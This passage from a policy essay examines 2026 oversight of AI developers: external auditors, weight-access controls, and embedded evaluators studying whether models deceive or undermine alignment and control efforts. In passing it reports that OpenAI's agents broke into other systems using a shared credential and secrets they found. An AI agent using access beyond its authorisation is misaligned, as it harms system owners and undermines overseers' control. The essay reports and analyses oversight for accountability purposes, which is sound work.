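The outside audits may never check who can copy the weights. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which gives most of the accord's text, describes controls on what models can do, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, but doesn't mention weights or staff permissions. The December statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, calls for controls "to ensure models do not access digital or technical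 systems in unexpected ways".

An auditor could still reach the subject through that commitment. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into other systems using a shared credential and secrets they found along the way. To judge whether a company can prevent this, an auditor has to find out which service accounts its agents can use and what those accounts can reach, which tests of model behavior alone would not reveal. The same search would uncover many of the ways engineers can reach model weights.

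An earlier set of White House commitments did cover the problem. In July 2023, seven companies promised to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards", according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023). More companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 of them on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score for securing model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies got zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with good but secret controls could also score zero. Even so, two years after the first promises, outsiders could not check whether most of the companies had kept their promise to secure model weights.

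The 2026 accord adds an outside auditor but doesn't define who qualifies. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, head of the audit firm Schellman, warns that two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls, or agree on a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and reports that clearly state what the auditor did not examine.

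Another auditor makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), and argues that rules would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both authors work for firms that would gain from such rules, but their warning about scope is sound, since a company could pass every audit in the table above while 283 people had a path to its weights.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

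On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its findings. Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive information but cannot veto its reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

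Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised this in September and compared such evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small for the job and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them.

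Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority. Anthropic could end METR's access, which a bank can't do to its supervisor. But Anthropic would have trouble doing so quietly, since METR could tell the public. METR's value therefore depends heavily on its freedom to publish, including about what Anthropic didn't let it see.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced a narrower arrangement with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Chief executive Sam Altman had said he would grant "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the pilot plausibly satisfies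 the White House Accord but falls short of Altman's promise.

The assignments concern how models behave and don't include counting who can open the weight files. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month assignment for six Apollo people to study whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour.

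Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work in public, and within three weeks it complained about them. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had reduced the whole assessment to "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, but they might not have heard about the dispute without the publication clause.

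METR may be better placed to examine weight security at Anthropic. In the pledge that Gyges quotes, Amodei assigned embedded evaluators to check that the company follows its "safety practices and commitments", which could include its rule that a second person must approve access to weights. METR's reviews in October found weaknesses in internal monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Embedded evaluators also increase the number of people with access but, like an audit program, they need to read only settings and logs, not the weight files. The end of a four-month assignment is an obvious date for their accounts to expire.

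### Does publishing the findings lead to repairs?

US government agencies have had outside scrutiny of this kind for decades. An inspector general has a legal right to an agency's records, reports to both Congress and the agency's head, and publishes most of the results. An AI company's auditor has none of these powers unless the contract grants them.

Yet auditors keep finding the same faults. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found departed employees' accounts still open at FEMA, and later at Customs and Border Protection, another agency in the department. By June 2024, agencies had not carried out 567 (35 percent) of the 1,610 public cybersecurity recommendations that the Government Accountability Office had made since 2010.

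Sceptics can point out that an agency stays open whatever an auditor publishes, and that its managers may prefer another bad report to a difficult repair. Some repairs also happen without publicity, as when the IRS removed former workers' access the day after its watchdog told the agency about it.

Supporters can cite the same numbers, because agencies carried out 65 percent of the recommendations. Some of the remaining 567 were recent, and others needed money that only Congress could provide. Publication also lets others notice when a repair fails. The figures don't settle the argument, because nobody can work out how many recommendations agencies would have followed if the reports had been secret.

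Publication might affect an AI developer more than a government agency, because a developer's customers can leave and its insurers can raise their prices. But customers and insurers need comparable figures from several companies, and a developer that discloses an embarrassing number while its rivals stay silent may only hurt itself. A rule that applied to all of them would remove that disadvantage, but the federal government has not always favoured openness. In August 2026 the White House kept its framework for evaluating AI models private, and Fortune (2026) quotes the policy researcher Chris McGuire's objection to "secret, voluntary rules".

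Detailed reports can also help attackers. Anthropic gives this as one reason it shares some information with evaluators but not with the public. A report that named the service account through which 200 engineers could reach the weights would save an intruder weeks of searching.

Security researchers usually wait for the repair before publishing. Hacktron's researchers published a step-by-step account of their route to OpenAI's code 50 days after reporting it, long after both companies had fixed their parts. Most excess permissions can be removed faster than a software flaw can be fixed, so an auditor could publish findings about them on a similar schedule. But poor logging or a badly divided network may take years to fix, and if the auditor has to wait, the developer can keep the finding secret by never finishing the repair. A fixed deadline of perhaps 90 days, after which the auditor publishes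 a less detailed version, would prevent that.

Some figures are safe enough to publish from the start. These include the number of approved readers, the number of people with a path to the weights, the age of the oldest unrepaired finding, and the share of planted faults that the company's own checks caught. If a developer reported that 283 people had a path to its weights, a spy would learn that it was worth trying to recruit one of them, but not whom to approach. The developer's board and customers would learn that 268 of those people were never meant to have that path.
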